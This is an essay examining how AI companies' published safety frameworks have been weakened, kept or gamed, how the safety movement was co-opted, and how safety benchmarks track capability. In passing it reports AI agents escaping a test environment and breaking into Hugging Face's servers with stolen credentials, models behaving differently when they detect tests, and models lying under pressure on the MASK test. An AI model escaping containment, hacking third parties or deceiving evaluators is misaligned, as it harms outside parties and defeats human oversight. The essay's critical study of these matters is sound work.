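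Other edits made the policy stricter. Since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the reviewer. Since July the company has had to disclose where it removes material from the public version. But the July revision also shrank the group of employees who must receive the complete report, from all staff with ordinary security clearance to at least 200 people, a minimum that is less than 4% of the company's more than 5,000 employees. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information, but ordinary employees are now less able to notice when a report leaves out something important.

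### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has changed in similar ways. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would not release a model that still rated "high" for danger after safeguards, or continue developing one that still rated "critical". In April 2025 it kept those two levels but tied them to required safeguards. It also stopped tracking AI's ability to persuade people under the framework and said it would handle this through other policies.

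The same revision now allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

Google DeepMind had added a broader clause to its Frontier Safety Framework two months earlier. The company wrote that some safeguards do society much less good unless all developers adopt them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it didn't list conditions. In September 2025 it strengthened the framework to also cover AI that manipulates people on a large scale and AI that resists its operators' attempts to correct it or shut it down.

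By April 2025, all three companies had reserved the right to do less if a competitor did less. OpenAI is the easiest to hold to its clause because it must announce when it uses the clause. In February 2026, Anthropic went further than the other two by making competitors' behavior part of the commitment itself. But Anthropic had also promised more to begin with, and it describes in more detail what it would do in each situation.

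### Did companies do what they promised?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and help people recognize AI-generated images. The White House did not set up a system to check whether they kept these promises.

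Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They searched policies, research papers and other material that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, and gave the company a point for each indicator that these documents showed it had met. They didn't count press reports or leaks.

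OpenAI came first with 83.3%, the equivalent of 25 indicators out of 30, and Apple came last with 13.3%, or 4 out of 30. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, took the top six places. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Companies averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 scored zero.

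A zero doesn't prove that a company broke a promise, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to publish how they guard against theft. Some of the companies that scored zero on protecting model weights mostly don't develop models, and Apple had signed less than six months before the cutoff. Conversely, a company could earn the point for advancing safety research without showing that the research achieved anything. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether companies would have done the same things without the White House's involvement. They had to rely on what the companies chose to publish, whereas King and Lenox could check the chemical industry's promises against a federal pollution database.

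Gallagher draws on the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that compares what AI companies do with their published policies. One case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity, meaning roughly that it could seriously help attackers. The Midas Project says that under the Preparedness Framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

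OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do this, but it also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the framework wasn't ambiguous.

Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, the rule has a serious flaw because uncertainty favors release when a safeguard depends on finding an ability the company can't reliably test for. The framework would be much stricter if OpenAI had to assume the ability was present until it could show otherwise. US organic regulators shifted the burden of proof in the opposite direction when they changed the voting rule for synthetic substances.

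The evidence for the complaint against Google is less certain. On February 12, 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had done additional evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model.

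The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro exaggerates the improvement, because the previous Deep Think had already scored about 45%, but the rise from there to nearly 85% still looks material. Google may well have run the tests it says it ran, but it published no results when it released the update.

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to compete with OpenAI, has a plainer case to answer. It finished its framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. The framework barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company said that the limit didn't apply to a model for writing code. Gallagher replies that lying is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do. If the framework contained no exception for coding models when xAI published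 it, this is policy-practice decoupling within seven days.

### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic has kept several commitments that took real work. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stronger safeguards although it hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to require them. With Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by any clearly more capable successor, and it published such a report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In September 2026, it promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and they had begun by the end of November.

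On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several failures from the policy's first year that outsiders probably wouldn't have found. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, so they could have underestimated the danger. Anthropic judged that the added risk was minimal. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, on the grounds that rushing makes tests worse. That may be true, but the change also relaxed a deadline the company had just missed.

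Some of the newer goals are easier to meet. By April 2026 Anthropic had achieved two goals from its safety roadmap, which were to launch a set of ambitious research projects and to finish an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. A company can do both without making any model safer. Anthropic has since replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

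### Did keeping the promises reduce the danger?

Nobody knows whether AI companies are keeping their safety promises, mainly because the tests don't give clear answers. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet automate the work of its junior researchers, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. When a developer finds this hard to judge, the public can't conclude much from its statement that a model hasn't crossed a line.

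xAI's limit on lying shows the same problem in miniature. The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% on MASK, just under the limit. It followed its rule, but few people would feel safe relying on a system that lies in nearly half the cases on such a test. A threshold can be precise and easy to check and still have little to do with safety.

Outside assessments are similarly cautious. According to Gallagher, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, found that 12 companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025 but that it remained uncertain how well these worked. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade the companies. In both 2025 editions, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing human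 extinction or a similar catastrophe. The grades reflect expert opinion rather than measured harm, and the institute has its own position on how fast AI should advance, having called for a six-month pause in development in 2023. Still, the grades suggest that a company can be the best in its industry at keeping safety promises and lack a convincing plan to prevent such a catastrophe.

### Marketing, competition or a bad rule?

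A company might weaken a promise because it made the promise mainly for its reputation, because competition has made the promise too hard to keep, or because it has learned that the rule doesn't work. All three can be true at once, but investigators would probably find different evidence for each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
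| **Marketing** | Internal messages choose the wording for its effect on sales or hiring; the company goes on advertising the promise after weakening it | The company bears large costs for safety that it doesn't publicize |
| **Competition** | Promises weaken when rivals catch up and tighten when the company pulls ahead | A company with a secure lead weakens its promises anyway |
| **Bad design** | Records from before the change show the rule failing; the replacement is equally demanding | The company knew about the flaw from the start; nearly all its corrections make the rules easier |

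Competition is the explanation with the most public evidence. Anthropic gave it as a reason, and all three leading developers adopted clauses about rivals, although they rely on safety to different degrees in their marketing. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race. If rivals alone had forced it to drop its promise to pause, its success might have led it to restore that promise. Its customers and revenue don't necessarily give it the clear technical lead that its policy requires, though, and the six-week delay may show that a stronger position made caution easier.

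The evidence that the policy was badly designed is mixed. Anthropic (2026) said when it announced version 3.0 that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years of use. The pressure on testers that Karnofsky describes is the kind of problem a company could discover only by trying the policy. But Anthropic already knew about the problem of reckless rivals in 2023, when it wrote an exception for an extreme version of it. The company made some of its reporting rules stricter, but it did not replace the pause with anything as demanding.

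Marketing is the hardest explanation to test because the best evidence would be in private messages. Anthropic's promises clearly helped it recruit. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many people joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He wants rivals to copy it, which is a respectable aim. But a promise can also attract employees for years before the company has to give anything up to keep it. Both a cynical company and an honest one would benefit from this, so the benefit doesn't prove a motive.

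### Whether publicity weakens promises

No study has shown that publicizing a safety promise causes a company to weaken it. There are too few leading developers for a reliable comparison, and all have faced the same sudden advances in AI and changes in government policy. The companies' records don't show an obvious pattern either. Anthropic has publicized its promises most and retreated furthest on pausing, but its original promise was also the strongest. xAI did much less to market itself as safe, and it appears to have broken its rule within a week.

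A better test would compare promises within one company. If Anthropic had weakened the commitments it featured in recruiting and advertising more than little-known ones that were equally hard to keep, publicity would be a plausible cause. Researchers would need to record how prominent each promise was before it changed, because journalists write more about a promise once a company drops it.

Publicity could weaken companies' safety promises or strengthen them. Lyon and Maxwell's theory of greenwashing suggests that companies will promise less if critics punish hypocrisy more than silence. Anthropic's description of its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments" fits that theory, but the company might also have chosen those words because it had learned how hard AI research is to predict. Publicity can also make it harder for a company to back away from a promise. Anthropic clarified its right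 to pause after readers objected to version 3.0, and it announced the training delay 12 days after the MisAnthropic Statement. However, Amodei called the delay a proactive step to hold the company to a higher standard, and Anthropic may have decided on it well before critics published the statement.

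## How companies absorb a movement's people, money and vocabulary

Whether an AI company suffers for weakening a safety promise depends partly on who is free to complain. Many of the people best able to judge these promises work for the companies or hope to, and others depend on grants from donors who invested in the companies. Companies and their critics also mean different things by "safety", which makes a weakened promise harder to notice.

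### Community mediation and the courts

The community mediation movement began in the United States in the late 1970s. Its supporters thought the courts were slow, expensive and unresponsive to what people and neighborhoods needed. Trained volunteers helped neighbors settle disputes without a judge, and many in the movement hoped this would also bring social justice and local control over resolving conflicts. Over about 25 years, the movement grew closer to the court system it had set out to replace. Patrick Coy and Timothy Hedeen divide this process into four stages in *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005). The AI examples below are only illustrations.

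| Stage | Community mediation | A possible parallel in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Early engagement** | Judges with too many cases and mediators with too few find that they can help each other. | AI companies seek advice from safety researchers, who want to influence them. |
| **Appropriation** | Courts adopt the movement's language and methods for their own programs. | Companies publish safety policies written in the movement's terms. |
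| **Assimilation** | Mediators come to rely on the courts, and settling cases matters more than changing neighborhoods. | Researchers and nonprofits come to rely on companies for jobs, money and access to models. |
| **Regulation** | Officials set rules for mediators, who must decide whether to accept them. | Lawmakers turn the companies' existing practices into legal requirements. |

Co-optation can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. If a mediation center gets 400 of its 500 yearly cases from one court, its director will hesitate to offend the judge. The Resolution Systems Institute's *How Courts and Community Mediation Work Together* notes that some courts refer cases to a center without funding it. A center can therefore depend on a court for cases alone, much as an AI safety group can depend on a company for access to its models.

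The most visible damage was to mediation's voluntary character. Early programs served people who chose to take part, but many courts now make litigants try mediation before they can proceed, though participants may still leave without settling. In the subtitle of his 2005 article *Coercion and Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation*, Hedeen joked that every mediation is voluntary, but some are more so than others.

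Influence ran both ways. Christine Harrington and Sally Engle Merry, in *Ideological Production*, identified three aims within community mediation: providing a service, transforming society and helping individuals grow. Supporters of each aim borrowed from the others, so people who wanted to expand a court service talked about community participation. A survey of 174 mediation centers found that they generally had several sources of money and cases, and boards that broadly represented their communities. Coy and Hedeen themselves write of degrees of co-optation. A mediator who helped thousands of people avoid a trial might reasonably resent being called co-opted, and Guevara Fino (2025) notes in *The inner struggle* that some scholars object to the word altogether because using it means judging activists morally in terms that don't match their own experience.

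The four stages fit AI safety imperfectly because some of the assimilation came first. People worried about AI helped create the leading AI companies, whereas courts existed long before community mediators. As Scott Alexander recounted on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, and OpenAI's founders presented OpenAI as a way to keep AI from doing great harm. Alexander compared the situation to a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties.

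### Environmental groups and their corporate partners

Environmental groups have worked with companies for decades, on very different terms. In 1990 the Environmental Defense Fund agreed to help McDonald's reduce its waste but took no money from the company. McDonald's gave up its polystyrene hamburger boxes within months. By the group's own figures, the partnership eliminated more than 300 million pounds of packaging over the next decade.

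The Sierra Club accepted more than $25 million from the natural gas industry between 2007 and 2010, mostly from the chief executive of Chesapeake Energy. It spent the money on its campaign against coal, which competes with gas. A new director, Michael Brune, ended the arrangement, but most members learned about it only when *Time* reported it in 2012. By then many were fighting gas drilling near their homes. The club may well have believed that gas was better than coal, but its members couldn't judge how much the money had influenced that belief.

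A company can also get a formal role in a movement's organizations. After BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, *The Washington Post* reported that The Nature Conservancy had given BP a seat on its International Leadership Council and had received nearly $10 million in cash and land from BP and its affiliates over the years.

Peter Dauvergne and Genevieve LeBaron argue in *Protest Inc.* (2014) that ties like these change what activists ask for. Groups that raise money with consumer brands tend to promote better products and stop asking whether people should buy less. They also attribute the change to harsher policing of protest and the decline of the communities that used to sustain it. Their account is plausible, but it relies on examples, and the McDonald's partnership shows a group can cooperate with a company and get something concrete.

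Better evidence comes from *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), a study of nonprofits of all kinds by the economist Marianne Bertrand and colleagues. They matched grants from companies' foundations with comments that companies and nonprofits submitted on proposed US regulations from 2003 to 2016. Shortly after a company gave a nonprofit money, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When a company's grantees had commented, regulators discussed the final rule in terms closer to the company's own.

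Companies may fund groups that already agree with them, so these results don't prove that grants change anyone's opinion. A grant could also give a group the staff to say what it already thought. But the timing suggests that money affects which groups speak up and when, and officials reading the comments may not know about the grants.

Donors can moderate a movement even if every group in it keeps its views. In 1986 the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found that foundations supporting the US civil rights movement had given mostly to moderate organizations, which could hire professional staff. More radical groups had much less money to work with.

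### Researchers inside AI companies

In the same 2022 post, Alexander gave the case for staying on good terms with AI companies. They employed capable safety teams, funded them well and let them study the newest models. In an open fight, the movement could lose all of this and turn other AI researchers against it. He argued that shaming companies would also do the most damage to those most responsive to shame, and could hand the lead to competitors who cared less.

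The safety work that Anthropic and its rivals have published since then supports part of this argument. A researcher inside a company can test a model before its release and may persuade managers to fix it, which an outsider usually can't do. These researchers are hoping for what Philip Selznick called informal co-optation, in which newcomers gain real influence over the organization that absorbs them.

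Safety advocates who join a company gain influence only if managers listen when safety conflicts with the company's other interests. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how reviewers can keep their jobs and titles but lose their effect on decisions. Deadlines leave too little time for review, or the reviewers can advise but not stop a release. Frimpong distinguishes this from "ethics washing", in which a company sets up a review mainly for show, because growing competition can also weaken a sincere review. The paper's comparison of Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft relies on public documents and reports, which can show that a review body exists but rarely show how often managers overruled it.

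OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, estimated that about half of the staff focused on the long-term dangers of AI had left. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on those dangers, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

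Departures can also leave a company with less internal opposition. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 safety researchers think it is moving too fast, and 20 of them resign. The critics' share falls from 40% to 25%, and it falls further if the company replaces those who left with people comfortable with its pace. Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the possibility of leaving makes a complaint more forceful, but that anyone who leaves can no longer complain from inside.

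Money can discourage people from speaking out even after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused, as Kokotajlo did, risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed it, and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. That summer, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also barred criticism, and released the people who had signed them.

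### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI then dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on October 1 and said the dismissals concerned the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organization. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured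 arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

On October 8 Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. If people can be fired for conduct that was acceptable last month, they argued, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

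OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave no further details. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

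Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI has good reason to control what employees send to outsiders, especially after a security incident, and people doing valuable safety work can still break a reasonable rule. They could also have broken a rule that nobody had enforced before. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the policy, the shared materials, and how OpenAI treated employees in other departments who had shared similar things.

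In a similar case in 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, giving as its main reason that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz discusses Aschenbrenner's claim that the company told him he was fired, rather than just warned, because of a separate memo about its security. Two disputed cases don't prove that OpenAI punishes dissent. Before the 2026 dismissals, 394 of its employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development, so many evidently felt free to take a position in public. But signing it didn't require them to disclose company information. Outside evaluators need employees to explain in detail what went wrong, and the dismissals could make that feel much riskier.

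### Jacob Coxon and the break with Anthropic

Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic. He warned that the company was behaving recklessly by continuing to develop advanced AI, Nolan reports, and in November he joined protesters demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously.

His resignation suggests that joining a company does not permanently silence a safety researcher. He also reached a far larger audience than most employees do. But he gave up his inside view of Anthropic's models and any chance to influence its next decision. Most of his colleagues stayed, but outsiders can infer little about their views from that. Some probably agree with the company, and others may hope to change it or have too much of their wealth in its shares to leave easily.

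Other former allies have turned against Anthropic. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely to kill everyone. Co-optation requires a movement's continued approval, and prominent parts of this movement have withdrawn theirs. Anthropic may have absorbed many of the movement's people but not its independent critics.

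### Donors with stakes in the companies

Over roughly the past decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take seriously the risk that AI could cause human extinction. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the most influential included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee. Both also invested early in Anthropic. Moskovitz's foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has been one of the largest funders of AI safety work.

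The personal ties are close as well. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run that foundation under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and now works at Anthropic. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Amodei joined OpenAI soon afterward. Open Philanthropy disclosed their relationship at the time of the grant, which let others take the conflict into account but didn't remove it.

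At the end of Anthropic's first day of trading, each 0.1% of the company was worth about $1.76 billion. Moskovitz has reportedly moved his stake into a nonprofit, so he may not profit from it personally. A subtler conflict remains, because a charitable fund that owns Anthropic shares has less to give to safety groups when the share price falls. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If much of that goes to AI safety, many of the groups that scrutinize Anthropic could depend on its success.

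Donors can influence what a small nonprofit says without threatening it, because its director can guess which public statements might complicate next year's grant. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has claimed that some groups were afraid to sign a statement critical of Anthropic. If so, Anthropic had more critics than it appeared to. But a group might have refused because it disagreed with the statement or didn't want its name next to those of people who favor faster AI development. Hendrycks also isn't a neutral witness, since he has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, though for a token salary.

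His own organization, the Center for AI Safety, is the best evidence that such funding doesn't always buy silence. It received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, and later organized the most prominent attack on Anthropic. But it is better known than most safety groups and probably finds it easier to replace a lost donor.

Kokotajlo sees "a real risk" that many people in AI safety are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose measures that would hurt the companies much. But he rejects the accusation that they are raising the alarm to help those companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump go further and say that safety advocates promote regulation that will favor Anthropic. The same funding ties expose safety groups to attack from people who want much stricter rules and people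 who want hardly any.

A study modeled on *Hall of Mirrors* could show whether grants from donors with a stake in an AI company change what safety groups say about AI bills. Researchers would compare the groups' statements before and after they receive such grants, and check whether groups without such donors changed in the same way. It would also help if every group published the percentage of its budget that comes from people who own shares in AI companies.

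### What companies mean by "safety"

Companies use "safety" for content moderation and reliable service as well as for the movement's main concern, preventing catastrophe.

| Meaning of "safety" | A typical failure | Who would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Preventing catastrophe** | A model helps someone create a biological weapon. | Perhaps nobody until an attack |
| **Moderating content** | A chatbot encourages a teenager to hurt himself. | The teenager's family, and later journalists |
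| **Reliable service** | An AI agent deletes a customer's records. | The customer |

All of these matter, and a company that works on them deserves credit. The problem is that it can improve one and get credit for another. For example, a company could publish accurate figures showing that its "safety" spending doubled, even if the increase went to hiring content moderators and its research on catastrophic risks shrank.

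Politicians had their own reasons to broaden the meaning of "safety". In November 2023, as Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, Vice President Kamala Harris said governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to harms that individuals already suffered. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) considered this smart politics. But he worried that people campaigning against present harms, such as surveillance and the mistreatment of workers, might win only audits and paperwork if they adopted the safety label, and lose the ability to challenge how AI companies make money.

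Chen drew on political scientist Naomi Murakawa's work. In the 1940s, the Truman administration promoted a "right to safety" to protect Black Americans from white mobs. By Murakawa's account, the goal gradually shifted from ending violence to modernizing the police. Chen feared that talk of catastrophe would crowd out attention to present harms. Many people in AI safety have the opposite fear, that content filters will substitute for protection against catastrophe. Because "safety" can refer to either concern, a company can satisfy whichever group asks for less.

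Governments later narrowed or dropped the word "safety". In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both kept testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, so some of a movement's work can continue after governments stop using its vocabulary.

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic use the word "safety" in 75 documents they had published by July 2025. The researchers searched each company's website for seven words, including "safety", "trust" and "harm", and took the top 25 results from each. They then looked for recurring themes and for what the documents left out.

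They found that the companies described responsibility for safety as shared with users, governments and society, but were vague about who would answer for actual harm. Google recommended caution about changing liability law, arguing that the wrong rules might "place unfair blame" or even reduce safety. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible". All three companies also presented safety as a process that continues after a product's release. That is realistic, since nobody can predict every use of a chatbot, but if the process never ends, there is no point at which outsiders can say it has failed.

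De and colleagues noticed many comparisons with established industries. Anthropic, for example, mentioned radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. These comparisons rightly make testing sound sensible. They can also wrongly suggest that AI already has an inspection system like those in aviation and nuclear power, where regulators can ground an aircraft or close a plant.

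The study shows how companies talk, which may differ from what they do. One researcher coded most of the documents, using categories she had developed with a colleague, so other readers might have emphasized different things. De and colleagues also defined safety broadly, to include equal access and inclusion, so a document about biological weapons could easily fall short of their definition. Because they gathered the documents at one time, they can't show whether the companies' use of the word "safety" has changed. A follow-up could compare each company's recruiting pages, sales material and technical reports year by year.

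### When a safety score mostly measures ability

Research can also blur the meaning of safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues asked whether popular safety benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, measure anything that general progress in AI doesn't already improve.

Ren and colleagues gave dozens of language models ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to combine the results into a single ability score for each model, which captured about three-quarters of the variation in the test results. They then ranked the models by ability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

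The correlation was about 0.8 for two well-known benchmarks. ETHICS tests whether a model can predict people's moral judgments, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common misconceptions. A correlation of 0.8 means the two rankings share about 64% of their variation (0.8 squared). A company could train a larger model, do no new safety work and still announce better results on both tests.

Results differed on other benchmarks. On WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored much worse on safety because they knew more. Of two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one correlated closely with general ability and the other hardly at all. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety research should concentrate on problems that greater ability doesn't solve by itself, since companies already have commercial reasons to make their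 models more capable.

The method is useful, but people could easily misapply it. A property can matter for safety even if it improves with ability. For example, a model that gives fewer false answers about medicine is safer for patients, whatever the reason. A benchmark that correlates highly with ability across many models may still be useful for comparing two equally capable models when one has had extra safety training. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since one that gave random scores would have a correlation near zero without measuring safety.

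The results also depend on which models the researchers included and how developers had trained them. Once companies train models to do well on a particular benchmark, the correlation between its scores and ability can change. The correlations from 2024 may therefore not hold for the models of late 2026, and researchers need to recalculate them regularly.

Ren and another group of colleagues applied the lesson in 2025 when they designed MASK, the test of lying that xAI used in its safety framework. Many honesty tests measure knowledge instead, because a model can't give a correct answer it hasn't learned. MASK first uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else, and counts a lie only when the model contradicts that belief. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, which made MASK a better measure of honesty than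 earlier tests.

The weaknesses extend well beyond safety tests. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025 and found that only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. A small difference between two companies' scores may therefore be due to chance. Models can also recognize that someone is testing them, a problem Balesni worked on before OpenAI dismissed him. If models behave better when they detect a test, and more capable models are better at detecting one, safety scores could rise while behavior in ordinary use stays the same.

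## When outsiders hold companies to their own claims

A public promise can also push a company to do more than it intended. Once a company has told customers and recruits that it is careful, critics can quote its words back at it, and employees can use them in arguments with their managers. Management scholars have studied this mostly in companies that advertise their social and environmental responsibility.

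### Promises that run ahead of practice

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen call a company's descriptions of itself "aspirational talk" when its practices can't yet live up to them. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility, they argued that this gap isn't necessarily bad, because it can prompt improvements. For example, a company that says it will be carbon neutral by 2030 gives its managers a target to plan for and its critics a date to check.

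The theory builds on the philosopher John Austin's observation that people do things by speaking, as when a priest marries a couple by saying the right words. Meeting a carbon target, however, takes years of work by people who had no part in announcing it. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021), in *Talk-action Dynamics*, therefore separate making a promise from what others later do with it. Staff may tolerate untested ideas in a brainstorming session, but they grow impatient if nothing follows. Managers often keep a formal goal vague so that different audiences can all support it.

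Even a vague promise can cause a company trouble. BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" inspired spoofs and increased the pressure on the company to give up fossil fuels. But Christensen and colleagues also warn that a company can take over a loose word such as "accountability" by making its own understanding of it the common standard. AI companies could do the same with "safety".

Both papers are theoretical, so they explain how talk could lead to action without measuring how often it does. Lisa Koep's interviews with corporate responsibility professionals in Britain, Ireland and the United States offer some support. According to Emerald Publishing, one executive told her that public statements act as a "commitment device". This testimony is useful, but it comes from people whose jobs involve making such statements.

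Two case studies show how the process can fail. In *When Aspirational Talk Backfires* (2021), Lucas Amaral Lauriano, Juliane Reinecke and Michael Etter studied an award-winning cosmetics company. Its high ambitions raised employees' moral expectations, so some saw hypocrisy where they might have forgiven a less ambitious employer. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic fits this pattern. *From the Substantive to the Ceremonial* (2022) describes a company where outside recognition at first helped turn talk into practice. Later the company felt misjudged by outsiders, and its talk became ceremonial. If other companies react the same way, critics who never give credit may lose some influence.

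### How banks came to repeat their critics

The fullest study of this process concerns the Equator Principles, voluntary rules for banks that finance large projects such as dams, mines and power plants. In the early 2000s, environmental groups campaigned against Citigroup, ABN AMRO and other banks over the damage these projects caused. Ten banks launched the principles in 2003. Member banks agree to assess a project's environmental and social risks, and to refuse loans to clients who won't comply.

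*Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment* (Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert, 2012) draws on 42 interviews with bankers, campaigners and other experts, and on more than 750 documents published between 2003 and 2010. At first the banks talked mainly about how many of them had joined. Campaigners replied that joining took little more than a press release and that lending had hardly changed. Some interviewees, including a banker, described banks relabeling project loans as ordinary corporate loans so the rules wouldn't apply.

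After about 2007 the banks talked more about training, reporting and putting the rules into practice, which were themes their critics had raised. Haack and colleagues use the term "moral entrapment" for the position of a bank that has publicly accepted a principle and would be embarrassed to defend ignoring it. They expect "creeping commitment" to follow, as the bank gradually does more of what it promised. The staff it hires to apply the rules can speed this up by pressing for wider changes. Several bankers whose employers hadn't signed worried that the principles "may get out of control", which suggests they thought signing had real consequences.

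However, a bank's promise to implement an earlier promise doesn't show that it has done so. Haack and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of change inside individual banks and can't tell whether criticism caused the banks to change their language. Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier (2019), in *Self-regulation in sustainable finance*, noted that no study had shown whether the principles advanced sustainable development.

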